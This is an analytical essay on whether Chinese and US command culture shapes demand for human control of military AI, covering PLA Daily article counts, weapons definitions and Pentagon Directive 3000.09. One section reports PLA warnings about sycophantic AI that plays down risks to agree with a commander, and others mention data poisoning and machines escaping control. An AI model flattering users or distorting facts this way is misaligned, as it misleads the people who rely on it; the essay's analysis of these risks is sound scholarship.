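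On Kikuchi's evidence, the two services turned to delegation mainly because they feared losing their communications links, not because they had come to trust junior officers more. Chinese reformers want delegation partly for the same reason. If expected jamming drives both forces, it may also explain more of their demand for AI than command culture does, because a navy that expects to lose contact with its ships has to buy machines that work without supervision, whether or not it trusts its captains.

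### How better communications encourage micromanagement

An admiral in the age of sail could not micromanage a frigate a week's voyage away, so the Navy's tradition of independence arose partly from necessity. Radio, and later data links, made that independence less necessary. A modern headquarters may see a ship's position, its sensor data and the same target the captain sees. It can send the captain a question or an order almost immediately.

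A commander who can see a subordinate's problem has several reasons to intervene. He remains responsible for the result, may know things the subordinate doesn't, and would find it hard to explain afterwards why he didn't stop a mistake he was watching. In van Creveld's terms, a good communications link seems to offer the commander certainty without the usual disadvantage to his subordinates. But if he intervenes often, they get less practice at deciding and learn to wait for him. He then has less reason to trust their judgment and more reason to intervene again.

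The first part of this happened to the Air Force in Bosnia in 1995. Clint Hinote, whose study Kikuchi cites, found that new information technology had made it easy for the officer in charge of a whole air campaign to direct individual aircraft, and that this happened during the bombing. The naval theorist Milan Vego likewise concluded that information technology had become a highly effective way to take initiative away from subordinates.

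American staffs that send steering orders to a ship come very close to skip-echelon command, which US doctrine discourages. They would presumably want the same access to an uncrewed ship, especially since it has no captain who could object. The people who write requirements for military AI often work at headquarters, so their habits may influence what the services buy more than the doctrine taught to lieutenants does. This weakens the prediction that US forces will care less than the PLA about whether higher command can control AI systems.

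Political stakes can also lead armies to centralize. Kikuchi notes Vego's argument that they tend to do so when their objectives are political or when they can't tolerate a subordinate's error, as in a crisis between major powers. This argument applies to American presidents as much as to Xi.

### Why networked missiles pull command toward the center

Even a Navy that trusted its captains completely might not let them choose when to fire. A modern warship can shoot down some of the missiles fired at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can stop ten arriving at once and three American ships have eight missiles each. If each captain fires when he thinks best, the target may defeat three separate salvos of eight, but if all 24 missiles arrive together, 14 get through. Kikuchi cites Robert Rubel, who wrote on mission command in the *Naval War College Review*, for the underlying point that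 effective missile combat needs a network and tight coordination among many ships.

To arrange that coordination, Dmitry Filipoff, another writer on naval tactics whom Kikuchi cites, would give the authority to fire anti-ship missiles to higher commanders who can see more of the battle. He considers mission command one of the greatest threats to massed fire. Aircraft that must meet at precise times also need a higher commander to coordinate them, since a dispersed wing commander may have fighters but no tankers.

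Missiles also undermine the main Prussian argument for delegation, that the officer on the spot understands the battle best. A captain may fire at a ship far beyond his horizon, using data from a satellite or a distant drone, and a headquarters ashore may know more about the target than he does. As Rubel allows, the captain will sometimes know more. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017), writing from the U.S. Army War College, argue more broadly that mission command starts with a preference for decentralizing but gives officers no tools for working out where control should be.

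Ships could keep both delegation and massed fire by coordinating with each other. In a scenario by Tom Clarity that Kikuchi describes, dispersed ships learn of a target during a brief period of contact. The closest ship chooses the direction and time of the attack, its neighbors follow with their own missiles, and ships farther away protect them. No admiral directs the attack, but every captain has to know what the others will probably do. Clarity thinks this would take remarkable trust.

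If some of those ships had no crew, the captains would need to predict the software's actions in the same way. They would have good reason to demand reliable software, but little use for a shut-off at a headquarters they couldn't reach. An admiral who kept the authority to fire would want the shut-off more than the reliability. The Navy's demand for controllable AI therefore depends on which kind of missile battle it plans to fight, and its current plans contain elements of both.

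### Nuclear, theater and tactical command

China and the United States control their **nuclear forces** in almost the same way. The RAND researchers expect Beijing to keep tight control of nuclear, space and cyber forces even if it gives special operations units and warships more freedom. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, so mission command does not apply to that decision. China's missile submarines may strain its central control somewhat, because their crews may need to handle warheads at sea, far from their superiors, but American submarines have posed the same problem for decades. For nuclear forces, command culture therefore gives little reason to expect either country to demand more control over AI than the other.

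At the theater level, both forces plan large operations centrally and are looking for ways to keep operating if the central headquarters fails. The Chinese chain of command runs from Xi through a joint operations center in Beijing to similar centers in the theaters, according to Wirth. The main American counterpart for air power is the air operations center. Wirth observes that the PLA wants technology that will help commanders at every level decide quickly and also give the party leadership more control over fast, distant operations. When American officers connect ships, aircraft and headquarters in one network, they also make both quicker decisions at every level and more central control possible.

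At this level, the two forces differ mostly in how they plan to handle broken links. American doctrine moves authority to lower headquarters. Kania describes a Chinese communications system with more redundancy than its Western models, including an extensive underground fiber-optic network supplemented by satellites and shortwave radio. "Flexible command" adds command posts that can recover from damage. The PLA thus relies more, though not exclusively, on keeping the center in contact, and some Americans recommend the same remedy. Frederick Coleman, one of the Air Force writers in Kikuchi's study, thinks that a complete loss of communications is now very unlikely if a force prepares for it. If the PLA's links do hold, it will lose few attacks by supervising its AI closely, so that supervision will be weak evidence for the "more control" version of the claim.

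**Tactical units** still differ most between the two forces, but the evidence about them is thin. Wortzel describes a 2018 exercise in which trainee sergeants ran an entire missile-firing unit, whereas earlier trainees had only carried out an instructor's orders at their own posts. The Chinese account called it a baby step. Chinascope's *PLA Trains Lower-Echelon Commanders in Joint-Operations Leadership* summarizes a PLA Daily report of an online exercise in which a battalion commander directed coordinated strikes by several kinds of forces. The brigade's leaders said such training had become routine, but they also reported poor firing decisions and weak coordination between the assault troops and the air-landed troops.

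That exercise places responsibility for joint strikes one level lower than Fuka, the wargame designer, proposed for US forces. But a battalion commander could coordinate many forces skillfully and still have little freedom to choose what to do with them, because headquarters had written the plan in detail.

Tran and Zhang take the older view that PLA infantry units are rigid and that the army hopes drones and AI will make up for their lack of initiative. They advise American commanders to jam Chinese communications constantly, because they assume the units would then stop functioning. However, they treat the rigidity as well known and describe no exercise in which it caused a unit to fail. Small Wars Journal's *The Limits of China’s NCO Corps and Future Warfare* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that better-trained sergeants have not fully changed a centralized leadership culture. The PLA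 has fought no recent war that could show how rigid its units are.

American small units have practiced delegation for longer, though unevenly. Kikuchi reports a common view that the Marines delegate better than the Army because they are smaller and more cohesive. Defense News mentions frequent complaints that American commanders micromanage. American and Chinese doctrine still differ, because the PLA writers Tang describes want regulations to define in advance what a junior officer may decide.

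Written limits of that kind would be easier to program into a machine than American officers' duty to use judgment. If the PLA can list the decisions a battery commander may make alone, its engineers can put much of the same list into a drone, and headquarters can check whether the drone kept to it. The PLA's more restrictive form of delegation might therefore make it easier for Chinese commanders to let machines act within fixed limits.

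## What Chinese military writers say about AI and human control

PLA authors often write that people must stay in control of military AI, but they seldom give party control as the reason. Their usual reasons are that software can't judge a complicated situation and that someone must be accountable for the result. American officers give the same reasons. This counts against the view that party control gives the PLA an unusual demand for controllable AI, though Chinese authors may not state all their reasons.

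### Human authority in PLA Daily

The best evidence comes from PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, which publishes nothing without official authorization. Lim, the political scientist who links the purges to Xi's interest in AI, therefore uses it to identify the positions the PLA has committed to, without assuming that its officers privately agree. Some of the newspaper's contributors have considerable standing. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies one as Hu Xiaofeng, chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

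Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then searched the full texts for Chinese keywords and for combinations of phrases that appeared near each other. An article counted as asserting the commander's final authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, typically with phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

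Lim did not sort the articles by hand, and warns that the counts show how often the newspaper uses certain language, not what each article means. An article describing American "human in the loop" rules might match the search even if its author wanted the PLA to do something else. The search would also miss articles that made the same point in unusual words.

Lim's counts for 2018 and 2025 are enough to work out some rough shares:

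| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share of the AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |
| Share of the AI articles | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.3 times |

Lim emphasizes that assertions of human authority more than tripled and that enthusiasm for AI did not displace them. But most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage. An article about a cargo drone need not discuss who makes decisions, so the fairest comparison is with articles that connect AI to command. Lim reports that these roughly tripled too. If they exactly tripled, the rate at which they asserted human authority rose by only about 13% in seven years, which could easily be due to chance.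 If ten more articles had asserted human authority in 2018, assertions would have grown only 2.8 times, and the rate would have fallen.

The PLA's public position has therefore stayed fairly constant, even though Xi's distrust of his senior officers seems to have grown a great deal over the same years. That distrust might have led to more insistence on human control, if leaders who distrust officers also distrust machines, or to less insistence on the commander's authority, if they want machines to replace officers. Neither change appears in the figures for 2018 and 2025. The two effects could have canceled out, or editors might have kept repeating an approved line.

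The newspaper's coverage of data grew much faster. Lim found about 340 articles over the whole period that linked AI to training data, sampling or data governance, including 71 in the first half of 2026. Some raise worries about reliability, warning that a model may direct fire at secondary targets because its training data were skewed, or describing systems that score well in evaluations but have little real ability because their training sets were too narrow. The coverage started from a very low base, and an article can mention training data simply to urge units to collect more. But if PLA writers were mainly worried about machines escaping their commanders' control, we wouldn't expect coverage of data quality to grow so quickly.

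### Professional reasons and party reasons

In Lim's examples, the reasons for human control are mostly about the nature of war and command. A 2018 article called people the "leading factor" in war. A 2025 article argued that AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. In the articles Lim studied, references to commanders, battlefields and the chain of command outnumbered references to party control by well over 20 to one.

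Lim cautions against reading too much into this ratio. The PLA does not separate professional responsibility from party control, so an author can use operational language for a political purpose. An article that defends the commander's authority may also be meant to protect professional officers from programmers or politicians who would take over their work. Officers have an obvious interest in arguing that a machine can't command, and that interest has little to do with either safety or the party.

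The ratio may also partly reflect the method, because an author discussing whether a commander or a machine should decide can hardly avoid the word "commander" but can easily avoid mentioning the party. A better test would compare these articles with PLA Daily articles about how officers should command people. If party language is just as rare there, we can infer little from its rarity in articles about AI.

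Mark Metcalf, who teaches at the University of Virginia, believes that party control is the PLA's main difficulty with autonomous weapons. He argues that the PLA wants the benefits of autonomy but must give the party absolute control of the army. At some point, the operator of an autonomous weapon hands control to the software, which Metcalf thinks PLA doctrine at the time did not allow. Yet none of the PLA sources he examined on the ethics of military AI discussed the party's interests, an absence he found conspicuous. He suggested that the party's role might be implicit.

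Metcalf had only a handful of fairly authoritative sources, but they are worth looking at for the reasons their authors gave:

- **Wu and Qiao**, writing in PLA Daily in 2020, worried that designers, producers, managers and users would share the blame for a weapon's mistake, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible.
- **Hong**, in a PLA Daily debate in 2021, wanted people to keep the "right to fire". His reasons were the law of war and the civilians killed by American drones. His opponent, Liang, expected unmanned systems to do nearly all the fighting eventually.
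- **Specialists at the Academy of Military Science**, in a 2019 journal article, listed dangers ranging from leaks of personnel data through commercial AI to a superintelligence that enslaves humanity.
- **Zhang and Yang**, of the National University of Defense Technology, argued in 2021 that the best weapon system combines people and machines, because it keeps the safety of human judgment along with the advantages of automation.

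The desire for control in these articles is consistent with party control, as Metcalf says, but it is equally consistent with what any army would want. The articles therefore add little support to his argument, which depends on what is known about the PLA from other sources.

In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) map China's domestic debate using official, military and academic sources. They identify the primacy of "Party-led human control" as one of its three defining principles, which seems to contradict both studies. The other two are a preference for ethical frameworks based on national sovereignty rather than universal ones, and a deliberate ambiguity that lets China cooperate internationally while protecting its security.

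The studies may have different findings because they use different sources. Official documents on the armed forces routinely affirm the party's leadership, while an engineer writing about target recognition may have no reason to mention it. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found that people working in China's economy, science, defense and diplomacy have competing practices, which pull the country's position on autonomous weapons in different directions. A study that includes more official sources could therefore find more emphasis on the party, even if the counts in every study are accurate.

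The studies also address different questions. Lim counted the terms authors use to defend human control, whereas a principle of "Party-led human control" describes who should have that control and to whom they answer. A PLA commander shares leadership of his unit with a political commissar, so when he keeps the final decision, his control is already party-led, even if an article about him mentions only the battlefield. Even if Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson are right about the principle, it doesn't follow that the PLA wants more human control because of the party.

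Metcalf's suggestion that the party's role goes without saying is plausible, but PLA authors often mention it. His survey of PLA writing on military ethics in general found plenty of political language, including a political officer's essay on "socialist core values". PLA Daily's October 2026 article on "flexible command" made centralized, unified command an explicit condition of giving subordinates more freedom. Whether PLA authors mention such principles may depend on who is writing, since political officers can be expected to write about politics more than computer scientists do.

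Censorship is a less convincing explanation. It can probably explain why Lim found well over a hundred PLA Daily pieces that discuss AI and data integrity together, but none suggesting that the purges might corrupt the data. An officer would take a serious risk by criticizing Xi's campaign in the commission's own newspaper. But an officer who thought that people must control AI to protect the party's leadership would have good reason to say so. The 2018 *Study Times* article on the "political attributes" of military AI shows that the subject was not forbidden then. An author might still hesitate to suggest that a machine could escape the party's control, because this would imply that the control was weak.

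The articles may come closest to giving a reason based on party control when they stress responsibility. The party can't discipline software as it disciplines officers, so if a machine made the decision and nobody was responsible, the party would lose one of its main means of control. "Only a human can bear responsibility" could be a professional way of stating that political need. However, the American military also needs a person it can court-martial, so the phrase doesn't show that the need is greater in China.

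Most of the explicit arguments about loyalty come from foreign analysts. For example, *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by NBR, an American think tank that studies Asia, suggests that if high-level corruption persists, PLA leaders could turn to AI command systems to overcome possible disloyalty. This version of the substitution thesis points toward giving AI a larger role in command rather than restricting it.

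### What the PLA would give up for control

Chinese writing is much clearer about the dangers of AI than about what the PLA should sacrifice to avoid them.

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defense industry researchers 16, and academics at other universities 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. Many of the experts feared that using insufficiently trustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, or lead to attacks on Chinese forces, and that the AI would fight badly.

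Bresnick's findings are useful evidence that Chinese experts were not uncritically enthusiastic about AI. But the articles all predate the current generation of AI, and Bresnick doesn't claim that the writers influenced the PLA. Fear of professional consequences may also have affected what they wrote. Bresnick therefore treats a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the writer thought the PLA needed to improve that technology, even if the writer didn't criticize the PLA directly.

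That is reasonable, but a writer can recommend better sensors or data without recommending that the PLA wait for them before fielding a system. Suppose an engineer writes that a drone misidentifies vehicles in fog and that the PLA should fund a better camera. He wants a more reliable drone, but we don't know whether he would ground the existing one until the camera is ready. To find out how much he values control, we would need to know whether he would rather field this drone now or a better one in two years.

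A PLA Daily (2020) article on the risks of military AI comes closer to discussing that choice. It warned that AI systems are fragile in complex environments, that several systems working together may conflict, and that an enemy can poison their data. It also warned that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. A country whose opponent can decide and strike within moments may then feel pressure to attack first. But the article predicted that countries would accept these risks because no great power would dare fall behind its rivals. It called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all sides held back, but each side does better by going ahead. An officer who believes this may greatly fear losing control and still not sacrifice any capability to prevent it.

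The newspaper also prints arguments for speed. An article in PLA Daily (2021) estimated how long it took to observe a situation, decide and act in successive wars: about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost no time for the drones that found and struck targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The article called decisions based only on a commander's experience dull and slow. It didn't say that the commander should give up the final decision, but if a battle leaves only seconds to respond, waiting for him to approve each action is a serious disadvantage.

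Recent PLA writing still emphasizes what AI can add. For the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with senior officers' public statements. They conclude that the PLA intends to use AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. It wants to integrate AI across its forces, combine information from different domains such as sea and air, get multiple agents to work together, and transmit data better.

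Such a network could also help headquarters supervise machines, because the links that carry target data could carry a stop order. But Wang and colleagues describe its purpose as more effective strikes, so closer supervision would be a side benefit. They also find that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognize major challenges, including that integration may create new vulnerabilities for an enemy to exploit. Nothing in their study suggests that these decision-makers want to slow down.

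Hong's argument that people should keep the right to fire is the clearest example of a proposal that would slow the military's response, since waiting for a person takes time. But PLA Daily printed Liang's opposing view beside it and told readers that the question was still open, so the exchange doesn't show a settled willingness to give up speed for control.

### Flattering software and automated decisions

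In June 2026, PLA Daily raised the newer problem of AI models that bend the facts to agree with their users, Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (South China Morning Post). The article's author traced this tendency to training methods and human feedback. A model that learns from users' approval may find that agreeing with them is the easiest way to get it. The article warned that such models could confirm choices commanders had already made, ignore the alternatives, and so cause miscalculations, losses and collateral damage.

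Keeping a human in charge doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a commander already favors landing on a northern beach and uses a planning program to compare it with a southern one. The program has learned to agree with its users, so it plays down a minefield in the north. The commander makes the final decision, as PLA Daily says he should, and sends his troops into the mines. An off switch wouldn't help, because he has no reason to use it. He needs a more reliable program or a deputy willing to contradict him.

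Sycophantic AI should worry a centralized army more than most, because one misled senior commander may decide for many units. Officers who tell their superiors what they want to hear would make the problem worse, since the commander's staff and software would then both agree with him. But Liu reports concerns about the quality of command decisions and the resilience of teams of people and machines, which would also apply to the U.S. Army.

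Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, was more enthusiastic about AI in *China Military Science* in August 2026. He wrote that the PLA should use algorithms to create the best plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. In the same issue, researchers from his university and the National University of Defense Technology came closer to the usual position among Chinese military writers, proposing that AI help commanders process information and develop plans.

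"Automate decision-making" could mean that software should make decisions, or only that it should recommend them quickly enough to be useful. Which one Zhu meant is unclear from InternetUA's summary. If he meant that software should decide, he was going beyond what PLA Daily normally supports, and in the PLA's main doctrinal journal. Xi had urged the armed forces in July to make more use of AI and autonomous technology, which may have encouraged Zhu. An officer who wanted to please the party that summer had more reason to promote automation than to warn against it.

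Two PLA Daily articles from November 2026 show the same mixture. *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), published on November 3, described research on how AI strengthens military forces as key to gaining an advantage in combat. Two days later, another article warned that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it, even as better sensors and faster computers made the battlefield look more transparent. A senior commander who centralizes decisions because he thinks he can now see everything may therefore know less than he believes.

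On December 3, PLA Daily again argued that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war, in an article on what commanders need to cope with algorithms. According to the article, algorithms are better at calculating quickly, recognizing patterns and processing large amounts of information, but people understand complex situations, make value judgments and bear ultimate responsibility. Lim found a very similar argument in articles from 2018, although AI has improved greatly since then.

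The enthusiasts and the skeptics may disagree less than they seem to. If a commander sets a drone swarm's targets and limits and lets it choose its own routes, he has still made the important decision, and the software has automated hundreds of smaller ones. PLA authors can therefore insist on human authority and still support a great deal of autonomy, as long as they don't specify which decisions are too important to delegate.

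### American authors give similar reasons

Even if every PLA author insisted on human control, this would support the argument about command culture only if American authors insisted on it less, or for different reasons. Nobody appears to have done a count like Lim's for American military writing. The available examples suggest that Chinese and American military writing are quite similar on this point.

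Responsibility is as important in American writing as it is in PLA Daily. U.S. Army commanders stay responsible when they delegate, and the Pentagon's 2020 principles keep its personnel responsible for the AI they develop and use. Chinese and American experts also share many technical worries. Bresnick notes that the U.S. military seems to face some of the same obstacles that worried the Chinese experts, including cybersecurity, communications in an intense war, and the difficulty of building trustworthy AI. The Chinese experts' complaints about military data, advanced sensors, and weak standards and testing may be more specific to the PLA. If so, the PLA has more to fix before it can rely on its AI, but that is a technical difference that political commissars didn't necessarily cause.

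Some of the similarity may come from copying. Metcalf explains that PLA researchers often summarize Western scholars' concerns instead of making their own recommendations, because making policy is the party's job. Zhang and Yang cited only sources from outside China, and their worries about collateral damage and gaps in responsibility resemble Western ones partly because they came from Western authors. Zhang and Yang may have repeated these worries because they shared them, or because foreign scholars' opinions were safe to publish. Either way, we can't treat the Chinese and American articles as independent sets of opinions.

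American views also vary. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary published by the U.S. Army War College, argues that the military should pay less attention to a model's reliability by itself and more to how well people and machines think together under uncertainty. Pfaff explicitly connects this to mission command. The PLA Daily article on sycophancy also discusses how people and software affect each other, but it treats the software's tendency to adapt to its user as a danger, while Pfaff treats adaptation as a design goal. This difference might reflect command culture, or it might reflect the subjects of the two articles, since Pfaff presumably wouldn't want a program to adapt by flattering its commander.

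The Chinese examples fit the "different kind" version of the claim poorly. If that version were right, we would expect PLA authors to focus on machines that escape higher command. They do worry about human supervision disappearing, and the Academy of Military Science specialists even imagined machines enslaving humanity. But they also worry about skewed training data, friendly fire, conflicting systems and flattering software, all of which can defeat a commander's purpose even if no machine escapes his control.

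The absence of party language might seem less surprising if we compared it with how American officers write about their own political system. The president commands the US armed forces, so a US officer could argue that people must control AI to preserve civilian control of the military. If American officers seldom make this argument in professional journals, Chinese writers' silence about the party may only show that soldiers writing for other soldiers tend to discuss fighting. A researcher could test this by searching American journals for mentions of civilian control, as Lim searched PLA Daily for mentions of party control.

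Such a study should also record what level of commander each author means. Lim counted articles that gave the final decision to a human commander, but the count doesn't distinguish a captain from a theater commander, and the "different kind" version of the claim depends on that distinction. Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies found in 2020 that PLA authors expected people and AI to make command decisions together. They also expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front, while people moved to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. In that kind of war, human control would mean control by senior officers far from the fighting.

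Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, begin instead with an infantry company advancing in the Indo-Pacific in 2028, with soldiers and autonomous ground vehicles in the same squads. In this scenario, the people closest to the machines are still at the front and could control them. The "different kind" version predicts this contrast, but the contrast comes from one summary of Chinese forecasts and one American scenario. Liang and Hong's debate shows that PLA authors disagree about how many people the front will need.

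## What each government has built, bought and ruled

Weapons rules, purchases and disputes with suppliers are a better test of the argument about command culture than official promises, because a government can lose speed, money or capability through them. But a government may also accept such losses for reasons unrelated to how its army commands.

| Explanation | What it would lead a government to do |
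|---|---|
| Command culture | In China, keep control with senior commanders; in the United States, let lower commanders use systems that have proved reliable |
| Law | Restrict weapons that can't tell civilians from soldiers, and keep a person answerable for each attack |
| Fear of accidents | Restrict machines most where a malfunction could start a war or kill friendly troops |
| Public opinion | Tighten the rules when voters, journalists or legislators object |
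| Industrial policy | Buy in ways that help its own companies grow, and write rules they can meet |
| Imitation | Adopt a weapon or a rule because the other side has it |
| Diplomatic advantage | Support limits that would cost its rivals more than itself |

Timing can help separate these explanations. An army's command culture usually takes many years to change, so if a government reverses a policy within a year or two, the cause is probably something else.

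### China's five tests for an unacceptable weapon

The narrow ban that Chinese diplomats proposed in 2018 became more precise in a working paper they submitted to the UN talks in 2022. China would have states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets five tests at once:

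- **Lethality:** the weapon can kill.
- **Full autonomy:** nobody can intervene while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effects:** it kills without distinguishing between targets.
- **Uncontrolled evolution:** it keeps learning and changes in ways people don't control.

A drone might hunt vehicles for six hours, be unable to tell an ambulance from an army truck, and have no radio receiver, so nobody could redirect it or call it back. It would meet the first four tests. But if its makers froze its software before launch, it couldn't evolve, and China's ban wouldn't apply to it. The ban also wouldn't apply if they added a cheap receiver that obeyed a stop order, even if enemy jamming would usually block the order.

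Diplomats could instead ban any weapon that meets even one of the tests, but that would ban rifles, which meet the lethality test. A workable ban has to pick out the features that matter most. In 2023, 14 states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed prohibiting systems that were unpredictable or indiscriminate. The proposal failed, but it would have covered the drone however its makers changed its software or radio.

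China's fourth test also makes its ban nearly redundant, because the ban covers only weapons that meet all five tests, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China ratified one of the main treaties containing that rule, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in 1983.

Under China's proposal, all other autonomous weapons would need only "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks this is closer to a person supervising the weapon than to a person approving every target. China supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", by which it means after states have agreed on definitions and on what the treaty would cover.

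Diplomatic advantage explains China's definition better than command culture does, because China gives up almost nothing by supporting so narrow a ban. Command culture could explain why the list includes termination, since a leadership that fears losing control would want to be able to stop a weapon. But the Pentagon's "governable" principle includes the same concern. If this fear had shaped the Chinese definition, we would also expect being impossible to terminate to be enough to get a weapon banned.

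The PLA might still secretly apply stricter rules to itself. Additional Protocol I obliges China to review the legality of new weapons, but Mako notes that Beijing reveals very little about how it does so. The UN definition is therefore evidence about Chinese diplomacy, but only weak evidence about what PLA commanders demand.

### Xi's instruction and China's drones

Xi addressed military AI on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body after its standing committee. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually building an "intelligent military system". He also asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions, better supervision of major projects, and stronger party leadership over the armed forces.

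The demand for testing is about reliability, but Xi's fight against corruption may explain it better than the PLA's command style does. He mentioned project supervision together with that fight, and investigators had already found corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force. A leader who suspects his suppliers of cheating will want to test tanks and missiles as well as AI. The demands for loyalty and party leadership were about people. Xinhua's summary contains no warning about machines escaping human control and no suggestion that the PLA should adopt them more slowly, though it is short and may leave things out.

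A second article by Mako, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), describes some of the systems that Chinese companies have built. The armed drones that China exports most widely, such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4, are mainly remotely piloted, with some autonomy in navigation and basic targeting. Mako thinks market demand and operational needs determined how much autonomy they have, so their reliance on human pilots is weak evidence of what PLA commanders want.

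Two newer systems are more autonomous. The GJ-11, a stealth drone that has reached operational testing, should be able to navigate, jam enemy electronics and strike targets with a high degree of autonomy while flying alongside crewed aircraft. In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated Atlas, a swarm in which one operator directed up to 96 drones. The company says the drones can identify targets, divide up tasks and strike by themselves.

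One operator can't closely supervise 96 drones. Checking one target per drone, at ten seconds each, would take 16 minutes. The operator would more likely approve targets in groups, or watch the swarm and stop it if something went wrong. The Pentagon would call group approval "human in the loop" if the groups were specific enough, and it would call watching the swarm "human on the loop". China's diplomats could describe either as human control.

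Some Chinese programs reportedly require a person to make the final decision to fire, but it isn't clear whether the PLA has bought Atlas or would use it that way. A manufacturer's demonstration is partly an advertisement. The PLA does seem interested in such systems, since one procurement request that Probasco and colleagues found was for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once.

If the "more control" version is right, the PLA should spend more than US forces on testing and shut-off devices for comparable systems. Mako finds little public evidence that Chinese engineers designed abort functions or auditable decision records into their systems from the start, while some American companies are developing similar safeguards. But China publishes less about its weapons in general, and NBR concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. The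 prediction is therefore largely untested.

Party control may even reduce the demand for safeguards. China's big defense companies belong to the state and have party committees inside them, and the policy of military-civil fusion brings universities and private technology firms into military projects. Mako points out that the party could use this system to impose the same legal standards on every laboratory and factory, but he thinks the party's priorities create strong incentives to favor speed and scale. If he is right, industrial policy is a better explanation than command culture for what China builds. But he relies partly on the absence of published safeguards, so the PLA may be more careful than it looks.

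In March 2026, the Chinese defense ministry demanded that people stay in charge of military AI, which required no sacrifice from the PLA. According to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control*, the ministry was responding to reports that the US military was using AI without restrictions. The Pentagon was then in a public dispute with an American AI company over such restrictions, which gave China an easy opportunity to look responsible. Diplomatic advantage explains the timing well, but command culture doesn't, because the PLA was just as centralized in February.

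### Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 rewrite

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the stated reason was fear of accidents. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which included human error, broken communications, coding mistakes and enemy cyberattacks, all of which would worry commanders in any army.

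The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials had to make and a working group to oversee the process. The revision added no major new limits on autonomous weapons, but experts thought it turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow.

Gallego wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation. An American weapon is supposed to meet all of these conditions before it enters service, whereas China's proposed ban would apply only to a weapon that failed every one of China's own tests. This contrast is between an American rule for American weapons and a Chinese proposal for an international treaty, not the rules the PLA applies to itself, so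 it is weaker evidence against the "more control" version than it seems.

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to apply. Just Security explains that the right level depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is, where it operates and how it might fail. For example, a brigade might send a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. It is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to search for them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on the formation and didn't choose the tanks individually.

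Chinese diplomats, like the US government, ask for "appropriate" human involvement without defining it. Command culture might explain the American vagueness, since leaving the details to the person on the spot resembles a mission order, but the PLA has no comparable tradition of mission command. A simpler explanation for the shared word is that both governments want to keep their options open while the technology changes.

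It is also unclear how much military capability, if any, the United States has given up because of the directive. When DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked whether the Pentagon had approved any autonomous weapons under the revised review, officials declined to discuss specific weapons. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon hasn't directly denied it. Some projects could eventually lead to one, such as Project Whiplash, which is developing armed autonomous jet skis. If no such weapon has gone through the review, the services may not have wanted one yet, or the procedure may have discouraged them from proposing one. Only the second explanation would show that the United States gave up capability for control.

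NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum, ordered a rewrite of the directive and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum was meant to speed up military use of AI and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. The rewrite still appears to be unpublished, so it is too early to say whether the new rules require less control.

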